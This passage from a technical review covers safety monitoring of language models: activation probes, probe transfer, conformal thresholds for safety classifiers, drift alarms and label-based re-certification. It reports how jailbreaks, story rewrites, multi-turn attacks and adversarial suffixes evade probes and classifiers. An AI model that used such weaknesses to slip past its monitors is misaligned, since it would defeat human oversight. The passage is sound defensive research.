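| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects a score averaged over all tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long prompt contains so many tokens that some harmless ones are likely to score highly. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average worked much better. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

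The ten-token design did not need labelled long prompts for training because it relies on the assumption that a harmful passage stays harmful whatever surrounds it. That assumption is reasonable for a request hidden in code, but less so for an attack that becomes apparent only over several messages, and the probe missed 26% of those. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. These results come from labelled test sets, which Kramár and colleagues needed in order to know which design to choose.

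Sometimes a probe no longer ranks examples correctly, so no threshold will help. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe that read a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.35 when it was trained on several datasets for a different task. On long answers, the scores were 0.32 and 0.12.

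Tests on the source data did not predict which probe designs would work on other data. Two versions of an attention-based probe both scored 0.63 on the source data, but after training on different tasks one scored 0.16 and the other −0.27, which is worse than chance. A baseline with no training, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 on short answers and beat almost every probe tested outside its training data. The useful information was still in the activations, since probes trained on each new dataset could perform well. These probes predict unreliable answers rather than harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to safety probes.

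### Moving a probe to a different model

An ordinary probe cannot move to a model with a different number of activations, and it may not work even if the number is the same. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of examples, or anchors. The method has three steps:

1. Run several hundred anchor prompts through each model, without labels.
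2. For each new input, combine the activations from all layers and measure the angle between them and those of each anchor.
3. Use the list of angles as the probe's input.

With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers per input, in the same order. The method assumes that different models place an input at similar angles to the same anchors, even if their activations differ. Bakker and Louizos tested it by training probes on some models and applying them, unchanged, to others. One task was identifying unsafe conversations, as labelled by a separate moderation model. On one dataset, the average AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained on the model they monitored and 0.864 for transferred probes. On another, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. On average across the two datasets, transferred probes kept 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance.

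The results were worse for model families that were not used to choose the probes. On the first dataset, AUROC fell to 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these estimates are uncertain because the newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. A probe that predicted whether GPT-OSS would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 after transfer, which is close to chance. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the transferred probe failed to use information that was available.

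AUROC also overstates how well the successful transfers would work in use. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses in detection at a 10% false-alarm rate than in AUROC. That comparison still assumes a threshold that produces 10% false alarms on the new model, and finding this threshold requires inputs known to be safe for that model.

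## Text safety classifiers whose error guarantee is corrected without labels

Conformal prediction chooses a classifier's threshold with a guarantee about future errors. The basic guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same domain as the labelled ones. A weighted version is meant to correct for a change of domain using unlabelled data. When Leong (2026) tested it on four text safety classifiers, the correction had almost no effect on three of them, and a common check on the weights gave its best possible value.

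### Conformal prediction

A conformal classifier returns a prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. An engineer sets aside nine labelled calibration prompts that the classifier did not see in training. Each gets a nonconformity score, which here is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake. The nine scores, in order, are

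0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70

The engineer wants the set to contain the correct label for at least 80% of new prompts. This share is called coverage. For *n* calibration examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.45. A new prompt's set includes each label whose nonconformity score is at most 0.45, meaning its probability is at least 0.55.

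If the classifier gives a prompt a 65% probability of being harmful, the set contains only "harmful". At 50%, neither label qualifies, so the set is empty. The classifier abstains if the set is empty or contains both labels, and a person might then decide.

The guarantee requires the ten prompts (nine old and one new) to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. This argument works for any classifier, but a bad one will abstain more or need larger sets.

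Coverage, like overall accuracy, can be high even if the classifier misses every harmful prompt, as long as such prompts are rare. A separate threshold for each class can prevent this, provided the calibration data contain enough harmful prompts. A classifier can also reach 100% coverage by abstaining every time, which means returning both labels, so coverage means little unless the share of abstentions is also reported.

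### Reweighting the calibration scores

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to new domains in which the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. They weight each calibration example by *w*(*x*), how common its input is in the target domain divided by how common it is in the source.

Suppose six of the nine prompts are plain questions and the other three, with scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, are role-play. In the new domain, role-play makes up two-thirds of prompts instead of one-third, so each role-play prompt gets a weight of 2 and each question a weight of 0.5, for a total of 9. A new role-play prompt adds a weight of 2, bringing the total to 11. The threshold is now the lowest score at which the running total of calibration weights reaches 80% of 11, or 8.8. The running total is 7 at a score of 0.45 and 9 at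 0.70, so the threshold rises to 0.70. A label is now included if its probability is at least 0.30, so the prompt that is 65% likely to be harmful gets both labels. The threshold rises because the classifier does worse on role-play, which now carries more weight.

The new prompt's own weight acts as a safeguard because the method assigns it to an infinitely high score. If that weight exceeds the permitted share *α* of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every label. The classifier therefore abstains on kinds of input that rarely occur in the calibration data.

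Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage holds if the weights are correct, the labelling rule is unchanged and every kind of target input can occur in the source. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights, which they can do without harm labels by training a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of coming from the target, the weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). Any constant factor cancels out.

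Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Under an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases, while the weighted version covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This was an easy case, because the data had only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two domain classifiers.

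Unequal weights make the threshold less certain, because it depends mostly on a few examples. The effective sample size measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for the nine prompts is 81/13.5, or 6. It would be 9 if all the weights were equal, and close to 1 if one prompt had nearly all the weight, so engineers usually worry when it is low.

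These weights are wrong under label shift, where each example's weight should be its class's share of the target data divided by that class's share of the source data. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) found that coverage fell well below the intended level after such a shift and recovered with class weights like these. Under labelling-rule shift, the inputs may not change at all, in which case every weight computed from them stays at 1. But if a new policy reverses the correct label for 10% of prompts, and the classifier had confidently classified all of them correctly, coverage falls by 10 percentage points.

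### A drift alarm for four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, combined weighted conformal prediction with a drift alarm that signals when to apply it, but tested the two separately. Of the four classifiers in the study, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small language models with the same architecture, fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are much larger, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

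The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two groups in the share of scores below any given value. If 90% of the earlier scores but only 60% of the latest ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.30. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). The alarm sounded in all 800 runs. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as detections and excluded the rest because the alarm sounded before the shift or also sounded on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The speed depended on the classifier and the shift.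 For example, paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa's scores and 86 with ShieldGemma's.

These figures do not show that the alarm can detect a classifier getting worse. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped and set off the alarm. Harmful prompts that scored like harmless ones are the ones a monitor misses, and they would not set it off. The alarm also sounded for text that contained nothing harmful. One collection hid harmful passages in long documents, but the classifiers read only the first 1,000 characters, which were harmless in 200 of the 300 documents.

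Variety among harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong tested the DeBERTa alarm on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of this traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. A real service might have more false alarms, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

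The alarm is less sensitive when harmful prompts arrive mixed with ordinary traffic. In a simulation, it detected them 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. But on the varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not resolve the discrepancy and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

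### Weights that became uniform

For the conformal test, Leong used 300 calibration prompts, 200 shifted prompts per condition and a coverage target of 90%. The domain classifier was a logistic regression on embeddings, the lists of numbers that each safety classifier computes for a prompt. Each embedding has 768 numbers for the two small classifiers, 3,584 for ShieldGemma and 4,096 for Llama Guard 3. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 so that no single prompt could dominate.

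The table gives the percentage coverage on the shifted prompts, first without the weights and then with them, followed by the effective sample size in brackets. The adversarial suffixes are strings of text optimised to fool a classifier.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5 → 98.5 (88) | 39.5 → 78.5 (46) | 58.5 → 60.5 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 79.0 → 81.0 (300) | 36.5 → 37.0 (300) | 90.0 → 90.0 (300) |
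| Llama Guard 3 | 54.0 → 56.0 (300) | 17.5 → 19.0 (300) | 63.0 → 73.0 (300) |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0 → 76.5 (300) | 19.0 → 19.5 (300) | 47.0 → 53.0 (300) |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the domain classifier separated the source and target perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of coming from the target, so every weight was close to zero, and the lower limit raised them all to 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300, the highest possible value, which would normally mean that the source and target are so similar that the data need little correction. Equal weights give the same threshold as no weights, apart from the effect of the new prompt's own weight.

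A domain classifier can separate source from target perfectly even when the shift is small. When the data has more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even if the examples were assigned to them at random. Leong tested this by randomly splitting harmless prompts into a false source and a false target. The domain classifier, using Text-Moderation's embeddings, was 94% accurate on its own training data but no better than chance on other prompts (AUROC 0.53). About 30% of the weights fell to the lower limit, and the effective sample size was 147.

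Dimension can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions and passed the same test with an effective sample size of about 289. Leong suspects that Text-Moderation's earlier training on nine categories of content made its embeddings easier to separate, but did not test this. Leong also did not run the random-split test on Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

A high effective sample size means the weights are nearly equal, and an engineer can check without labels whether they should be. Nearly equal weights are correct if the domain classifier does no better than chance on held-out inputs, but they mean the correction has failed if the classifier separates the domains almost perfectly. The share of weights at the limit can also reveal a failure. For DeBERTa on adversarial suffixes, the effective sample size of 206 looked moderate, but 92.7% of the weights were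 at the lower limit and coverage hardly improved.

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, prove a bound that supports the same point for a related method. With 95% confidence, the coverage error is at most a term for the remaining mismatch between the domains plus a second term, which is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. A high effective sample size reduces only the second term. At an effective sample size of 300, that term is still 36 percentage points, so the bound guarantees little for a calibration set of this size.

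Leong's implementation also removed the safeguard that would have exposed the problem. It gives every new prompt a weight of 1, whereas the theorem requires the prompt's own estimated weight. With 300 calibration weights of 0.1, the new prompt has 1/31 of the total, or about 3%. If the domain classifier had confidently assigned that prompt to the target domain, its own weight would have been 10, which is 25% of the total and exceeds the permitted 10%. The set would then have contained both labels, which amounts to abstaining. Abstaining on nearly every prompt would make the classifier useless, but it would also alert the operator to the problem.

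### Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which combines the original numbers into a smaller set that keeps as much of their variation as possible. The domain classifier could no longer separate the groups perfectly. On jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample size fell from 300 to 19.6 for Llama Guard 3 and to 85.0 for ShieldGemma.

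The failure returned as the number of dimensions increased. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's effective sample size was back at 300, while Llama Guard 3's was 135. With 128, the weights collapsed for both. The safe number probably depends on the embeddings and the amount of data, so an engineer can't assume that 32 will work elsewhere. Using too few dimensions could also discard differences that matter for the correction. Leong measured the recovery in coverage only on jailbreaks.

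Llama Guard 3's result also rests on little evidence, because its effective sample size is about 20, so the 90% threshold depends on the equivalent of about two high-scoring prompts.

The coverage figures are hard to interpret because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted prompts were harmful, so the change was not covariate shift alone. Class weights could not have corrected for it either, because there were no harmful calibration prompts to weight.

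Coverage can still rise in this set-up, but possibly because the classifier abstains more often. A harmless prompt's nonconformity score is the classifier's probability that it is harmful. If the unweighted threshold is 0.20, a harmful prompt is covered only if its probability of harm is at least 0.80. If reweighting raises the threshold to 0.70, every harmful prompt from 0.30 upwards is covered, but the classifier abstains on those between 0.30 and 0.70 by giving them both labels. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained, so the improvement from 55.5% to 88.5% may come largely from prompts passed to reviewers. That could be a good outcome for a monitor with enough reviewers, but it is not evidence that the classifier's verdicts improved.

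The implementation also departs from the theorem in smaller ways. For example, it limits the weights and does not correct for unequal numbers of source and target prompts. Leong calls the method a heuristic without a guarantee. The evidence for collapsed weights is stronger than the evidence for recovery because it does not depend on these choices or on the labels.

### What newer guarantees assume

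Even a faithful implementation has to estimate the weights. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage as exact if the weights are correct and approximate if they are nearly correct. Several recent methods account for estimation errors, but each assumes something about how the domains are related.

In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights while estimating them, then raise the coverage target to compensate. Correct weights average 1 over the source data, so the shortfall below 1 shows how much of the target distribution the cap has left out. If the capped weights average 0.97, the method raises the coverage target by about three percentage points. The weights in Leong's collapsed cases averaged 0.1, so the same formula gives a shortfall of 0.9, and no possible coverage target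 would be high enough. The guarantee assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged and that the estimator can at least approximately represent the true weights.

The usual weighted guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) raises the coverage level to give a high-confidence guarantee for the set actually in use. This method also requires that the labelling rule stay the same.

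When some target inputs have no counterpart in the source data, Laghuvarapu and colleagues exclude them, so their correction and guarantee cover only the remaining inputs. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples. A monitor would need another way to handle the excluded inputs, which are likely to be the most unfamiliar.

For label shift, *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) computes a range of plausible class weights and builds prediction sets that allow for all of them. The guarantee assumes pure label shift and requires calculating the worst case over that range exactly. The published conformal results are empirical, and the guarantee does not cover them, because they approximate the worst case by random sampling.

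In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on target inputs with pseudo-labels. They assume that class shares stay the same and that the inputs in each class move only a limited distance. The guaranteed coverage is the target level minus both the classifier's source loss and a term for the size of the shift, so it is always below the target. On heavily distorted CIFAR-10 photographs with a target of 80%, plain pseudo-labels gave 29.1% coverage, slightly less than calibration on source data. A version that assigns random labels to uncertain images reached 78.4%, but its prediction sets contained an average of 4.8 of the ten classes.

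*WATCH*, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), tests two assumptions: that the labelling rule is unchanged and that the weights are correct. For each new case, it computes the share of calibration weight that belongs to scores higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. If both assumptions hold, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method keeps a running total, called a weighted conformal martingale, that starts at 1 and tends to grow if the values are spread unevenly. Under the assumptions, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a total that high is strong evidence that the rule has changed or the weights are wrong.

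A second martingale uses only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds but the second martingale raises no alarm, the labelling rule has probably shifted. In tests with such shifts on three datasets, the main alarm was more than three times as fast as a comparable sequential test for rising error. But it needs the true label of each new case to compute the score. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample to its original theorem and corrected the theorem by adding the condition that a new case must not depend on the order of earlier ones.

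The identification problem in the two-worlds example also affects prediction sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs pairs of targets that have identical inputs but need different thresholds for one class. Without target labels, any method that reaches the required coverage for every class in both targets must return unnecessarily large sets in at least one.

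Methods for less restricted shifts therefore use target labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) combines a small labelled target sample with a larger source sample when the labelling rule drifts. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses recent target labels to learn where an old classifier is likely to fail. By Han and colleagues' formula, a two-class monitor needs at least 42 labelled target cases per class to get finite thresholds for both classes at 90% coverage of each and 95% confidence.

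## Certifying an adapted monitor with a few fresh labels

People can also check an adapted monitor directly with a small set of target labels, without assuming anything about how the two domains differ. They label a random sample of recent cases, count the monitor's errors and compute a certificate. The adaptation can still use unlabelled data alone, because the labels are needed only to test whether it worked.

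### How Drift2Act uses labels

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, combine this check with unlabelled warning signs in a system called Drift2Act. Each time a new input arrives, it does the following:

1. It compares the features of the latest 256 inputs with those of 2,048 reference inputs, and checks whether the model's predictions have become less certain. Any labels that have already arrived also show whether calibration has worsened.
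2. From these signals, it estimates the probability of four states: no shift, covariate shift, labelling-rule shift, and a shift confined to one subgroup.
3. It requests labels for a random sample from a window of 1,024 recent inputs. The sample has 8 inputs in calm periods, 32 if a signal is strong or the certificate is close to the limit, and 64 if the certificate is over the limit.
4. It counts the errors in the sample and computes an upper bound on the error rate in the window.
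5. If the bound is within the limit, the model keeps running, and the system chooses between doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting to recent inputs and buying more labels. If the bound is over the limit, the system hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier, validated model. If it has rolled back too recently, it schedules retraining instead.

The minimum of eight labels matters because the unlabelled signals can miss a harmful shift. The researchers simulated labelling-rule shift on two datasets by swapping the labels of some classes without changing the images. Only the calibration signal, which needs labels, can reveal that change.

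### The upper bound

If a monitor is checked once on *n* random labeled cases, Hoeffding's inequality says the chance that its true error rate exceeds the observed rate by more than *ε* is at most e<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>. With 100 labels and a 5% risk of being wrong, the margin *ε* is about 12 percentage points.

Drift2Act repeats the check at every step and chooses the sample size as it goes, so it divides the total risk *δ* among all steps and sample sizes. Step *t* receives *δ*<sub>*t*</sub> = 6*δ*/(π²*t*²). These shares add up to *δ*, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Splitting each step's share among sample sizes in the same way gives

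true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(π²*n*²/(6*δ*<sub>*t*</sub>)) / (2*n*) )

With *δ* at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every bound the system ever computes is correct, whatever the shift. The main condition is that the examples to be labelled are sampled at random. Labels that an active-learning method requests because the model is uncertain do not count towards the bound, so Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving part of the labelling budget for random checks.

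The bound covers the overall error rate, not the miss rate, so a monitor that misses every unsafe input can still pass certification if unsafe inputs are rare.

Late labels also limit the certificate to past inputs. In the experiments, labels arrived after 50 steps, so the 1,024-input window ended 50 steps before the present. If a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 60%, the average error in the window does not pass 20% until about 330 steps later, and until then the model can keep running without violating the guarantee.

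### Results that do not fit together

The researchers tested Drift2Act on Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at several hospitals, and on DomainNet, a set of images of objects in styles such as sketches and paintings. The error rate limit was 20%.

| Method | Camelyon17: steps over the limit | Camelyon17: steps to recover | DomainNet: steps over the limit | DomainNet: steps to recover |
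|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 63 | 260 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 74 | 6 | 110 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 14 | 132 |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 7 | 98 | 11 | 141 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 1 | 88 |

Drift2Act has the best figures in every column, but the figures contradict the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of the shift until the error rate is within the limit, so a run that never exceeds the limit should have a recovery time of zero, not 62. The costs are also inconsistent. Adapting at every step has a cost of one unit per step, and on Camelyon17 it took 74 steps to recover. Its total cost should therefore be at least 74 units, but the reported total is 58.

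The printed bound is also too loose for the printed settings. With 64 labels and no errors, it is 31% at the first step and 45% at the thousandth, so it could never fall below the 20% limit and the system would hand over every case. But Drift2Act reportedly intervened in only 10% of the steps where the Camelyon17 model was already safe, so the experiments must have used a different bound, more labels per check or different definitions. The mathematics of the certificate still holds, but the table is weak evidence of how well the system works or how many labels it needs.

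As expected, the reported recovery time on Camelyon17 rose with label delay, from 54 steps with immediate labels to 62 with a delay of 50 steps and 78 with a delay of 100. With the usual delay, raising the label budget from 1,000 to 5,000 cut recovery time from 86 steps to 55.

### A certificate and an alarm from the same labels

A drift alarm such as that of Podkopaev and Ramdas sounds when a lower bound on the error rate rises above the limit, whereas certifying a monitor requires an upper bound below that limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and people label 100 random cases once, finding 15 errors. With a margin of 12 points, the lower bound is about 3% and the upper bound is about 27%, so the alarm stays silent but the monitor cannot be certified.

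| Labelled cases | Errors | Lower bound | Upper bound | Alarm | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 100% | no | no |
| 100 | 15 | 2.8% | 27.2% | no | no |
| 100 | 40 | 27.8% | 52.2% | yes | no |
| 600 | 90 | 10.0% | just under 20% | no | yes |

Scarce labels therefore keep the alarm silent, which an operator could mistake for a good sign, but they also prevent certification. An operator who treats silence as permission to continue could do so without any evidence, as the top row shows.

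### How many labels a certificate needs

To certify detection, people need to label unsafe cases. Suppose a monitor catches all 59 unsafe cases in a random sample. If its true detection rate were 95% or less, the chance of this would be at most 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. The result therefore supports a detection rate above 95% at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one case, the same claim requires a sample with 93 unsafe cases.

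The team has to choose between these tests in advance. If it plans to stop at 59 cases when the monitor catches them all but continue to 93 when it misses one, a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 95% has a 7.5% chance of passing, not 5%. Good monitors can also fail. One that detects 97% of unsafe cases has only a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row.

Most of the cost lies in finding unsafe cases. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, 59 unsafe cases require about 5,900 random labels, and 93 require about 9,300. These are averages, and a team that wants a 95% chance of finding at least 59 should plan for about 7,300. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the general relation. With *N* random labels, an unsafe share of *ε* and a detection rate of *G*, the variance of the estimated detection rate is about

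*G*(1 − *G*) / (*Nε*)

Halving the unsafe share therefore doubles the number of labels needed for the same precision. Checking the false-alarm rate takes far fewer labels, because almost every case sampled at random is safe.

### Why flagged cases cannot reveal misses

Labelling only the flagged cases can't show what share of unsafe cases a monitor detects, because it leaves out the ones the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor flags 150 of 10,000 cases, and people find that 90 of those are unsafe. If the other 9,850 cases include 10 unsafe ones, the monitor detects 90% of all unsafe cases. If they include 210, it detects 30%.

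Labels on flagged content show how often a flag is correct. Meta measures this with its *precision metric*, for which reviewers label samples of content the company has already acted on. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%, but acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what the company misses.

### Sampling by score

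A cheaper method labels high-scoring cases more often and low-scoring cases less often, but gives every case a known chance of selection. Each labelled case then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. In this invented example, a service has 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are unsafe:

| Score | Cases | Unsafe cases | Chance of selection | Labels | Unsafe cases found, on average | Each counts as |
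|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 900 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Low | 90,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 900 | 1 | 100 |

The 1,900 labels include about 91 unsafe cases, compared with 19 under random sampling. Because the weights are unequal, their effective sample size is about 53, which random sampling would need about 5,300 labels to match.

The method is weakest for low-scoring unsafe cases, which are the ones the monitor passes. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of all unsafe cases. The simple rule of 59 does not apply to a weighted sample, so the certificate needs a bound that accounts for the weights.

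*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates how much harmful content users see, including content that existing filters miss. Each item's sampling weight is its number of views times its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item can be selected. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) applies the same principle to estimating a classifier's F1 score on rare categories.

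### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Another way to save money is to have a language model label most of the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this made labelling about 15 times faster and cut its cost by more than 90%. But when harm is rare, even a tiny false-positive rate causes large errors. If 0.1% of items are harmful, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, more than half of its "harmful" labels are wrong.

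Such labels can make a good monitor look bad. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling model's. Its measured detection rate against these labels would be about 46%. If both models instead miss the same kinds of harmful items, the monitor's misses on those items won't be counted.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use a few human labels to correct an estimate based on a model's labels. Suppose a monitor's error rate is 8% on 10,000 cases labelled by a model. On another 200 cases, its error rate is 7% by the model's labels and 12% by human labels. The corrected estimate is 8% plus the 5-point difference, or 13%. This estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is poor, but a better model gives a narrower confidence interval.

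In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a drift alarm on this method, using 1 human label and 15 model labels at each step. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm sounded at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using human labels alone, so adding model labels cut the delay only from about 200 steps to about 160. A method without human labels never raised an alarm.

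*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to estimate how often a language-model judge is wrong, then applies a stricter limit to the judge's results. Suppose we want to show that a system fails less than 25% of the time, using a judge that recognises 90% of failures and reports 10% of successes as failures. A true failure rate of 25% would then appear as 30%. The 90% and 10% figures are uncertain because they come from only 100 human labels, 25 of them failures. To allow for this, the formula certifies the system only if the judge reports failures in fewer than 25% of 10,000 further cases, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%.

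With the 100 human labels alone, the observed failure rate would have to be below about 18%, so the 10,000 extra labels make little difference here. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a true rate of 24% would be low enough, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. With a poor judge, the method does worse than using the human labels alone.

### What repeated updates do to confidence

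A 95% certificate can be wrong 5% of the time. If a team certifies ten updates on fresh samples, and every version is just bad enough to deserve to fail, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team can allow each certificate a risk of 0.5%. Each monitor must then catch all of 104 unsafe cases to pass, up from 59.

If the number of updates has no limit, the team can use Drift2Act's shrinking shares. The first certificate would need 69 unsafe cases and the tenth 158, and the number would keep rising slowly with every later certificate.

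Reusing one test set saves labels, but if developers see which unsafe cases the monitor missed and train on them, the next version may pass because it has learned those cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a safeguard from earlier work, which is to round the test results before developers see them and divide the allowed risk of wrongly passing a version among all the versions they might produce.

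Suppose the engineers learn only whether each version passed. There is then one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each result), four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten rounds. If the 5% is divided equally among them, a version must catch all of 194 unsafe cases to pass. The same 194 cases can be reused in all ten rounds, whereas ten fresh sets of 104 would require 1,040 cases. Feng and colleagues present less conservative corrections, which approved substantially more of the beneficial updates in their tests while still controlling the risk of approving bad ones.

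This saving lasts only while the test set represents the target domain. If a monitor needs another update because its inputs have changed, the old test cases may no longer be relevant, and the team has to label new ones.

### A procedure for re-certification

After an adaptation, a team can re-certify its monitor in six steps:

1. **Freeze the adapted monitor.** Save its weights, its normalisation statistics and its threshold, and switch off further adaptation. A certificate for this version does not cover the next one.
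2. **Label fresh target cases under the original written rule.** Draw them at random, or with known probabilities, and exclude any that helped to train the monitor or set its threshold. Hide the monitor's verdicts from the raters. In the system described in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), the experts who write the policy are its final interpreters, and trained specialists label the reference sets. If the rule itself needs to change, the people responsible should change it openly before anyone labels a case.
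3. **Check that raters agree.** Have two people label some of the cases independently, and refer disagreements to the rule's authors. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two people who rated the danger of language-model answers had a kappa of 0.66, while two automated judges showed almost no agreement with either of them. A single wrong label can decide a test that allows no misses.
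4. **Test misses and false alarms separately, and for each category of harm.** Set the limits before seeing the results. If a category makes up 2% of unsafe cases, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none of it. Certifying ten categories separately takes 590 unsafe cases, or 1,040 if all ten claims are to hold together with 95% confidence.
5. **Compare the adapted monitor with the unadapted one on the same cases.** Only the cases on which they disagree matter. If the new monitor catches 20 unsafe cases that the old one missed, and misses 8 that the old one caught, the chance of a result this favourable between equally good monitors is about 2%. The 8 new misses still need a close look, because they may all belong to one category.
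6. **Set the conditions for rollback before the monitor goes into use.** These might be a certificate over the limit, a new kind of input, a change in the rule or an interruption in the supply of labels. If the old monitor is also unsafe in the new domain, the fallback should be human review.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a simpler version of such a procedure. They added a small probe to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to predict when the classifier's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy and reverse that verdict. They then introduced ten unfamiliar categories of harmful content, one at a time, with ten runs per category. After each alarm, the system obtained up to 300 labels per attempt to update the probe and used a separate set of 300 to test it. The update passed if the detection rate had fallen by no more than five percentage points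 from its level before the shift and the false alarm rate had risen by no more than five.

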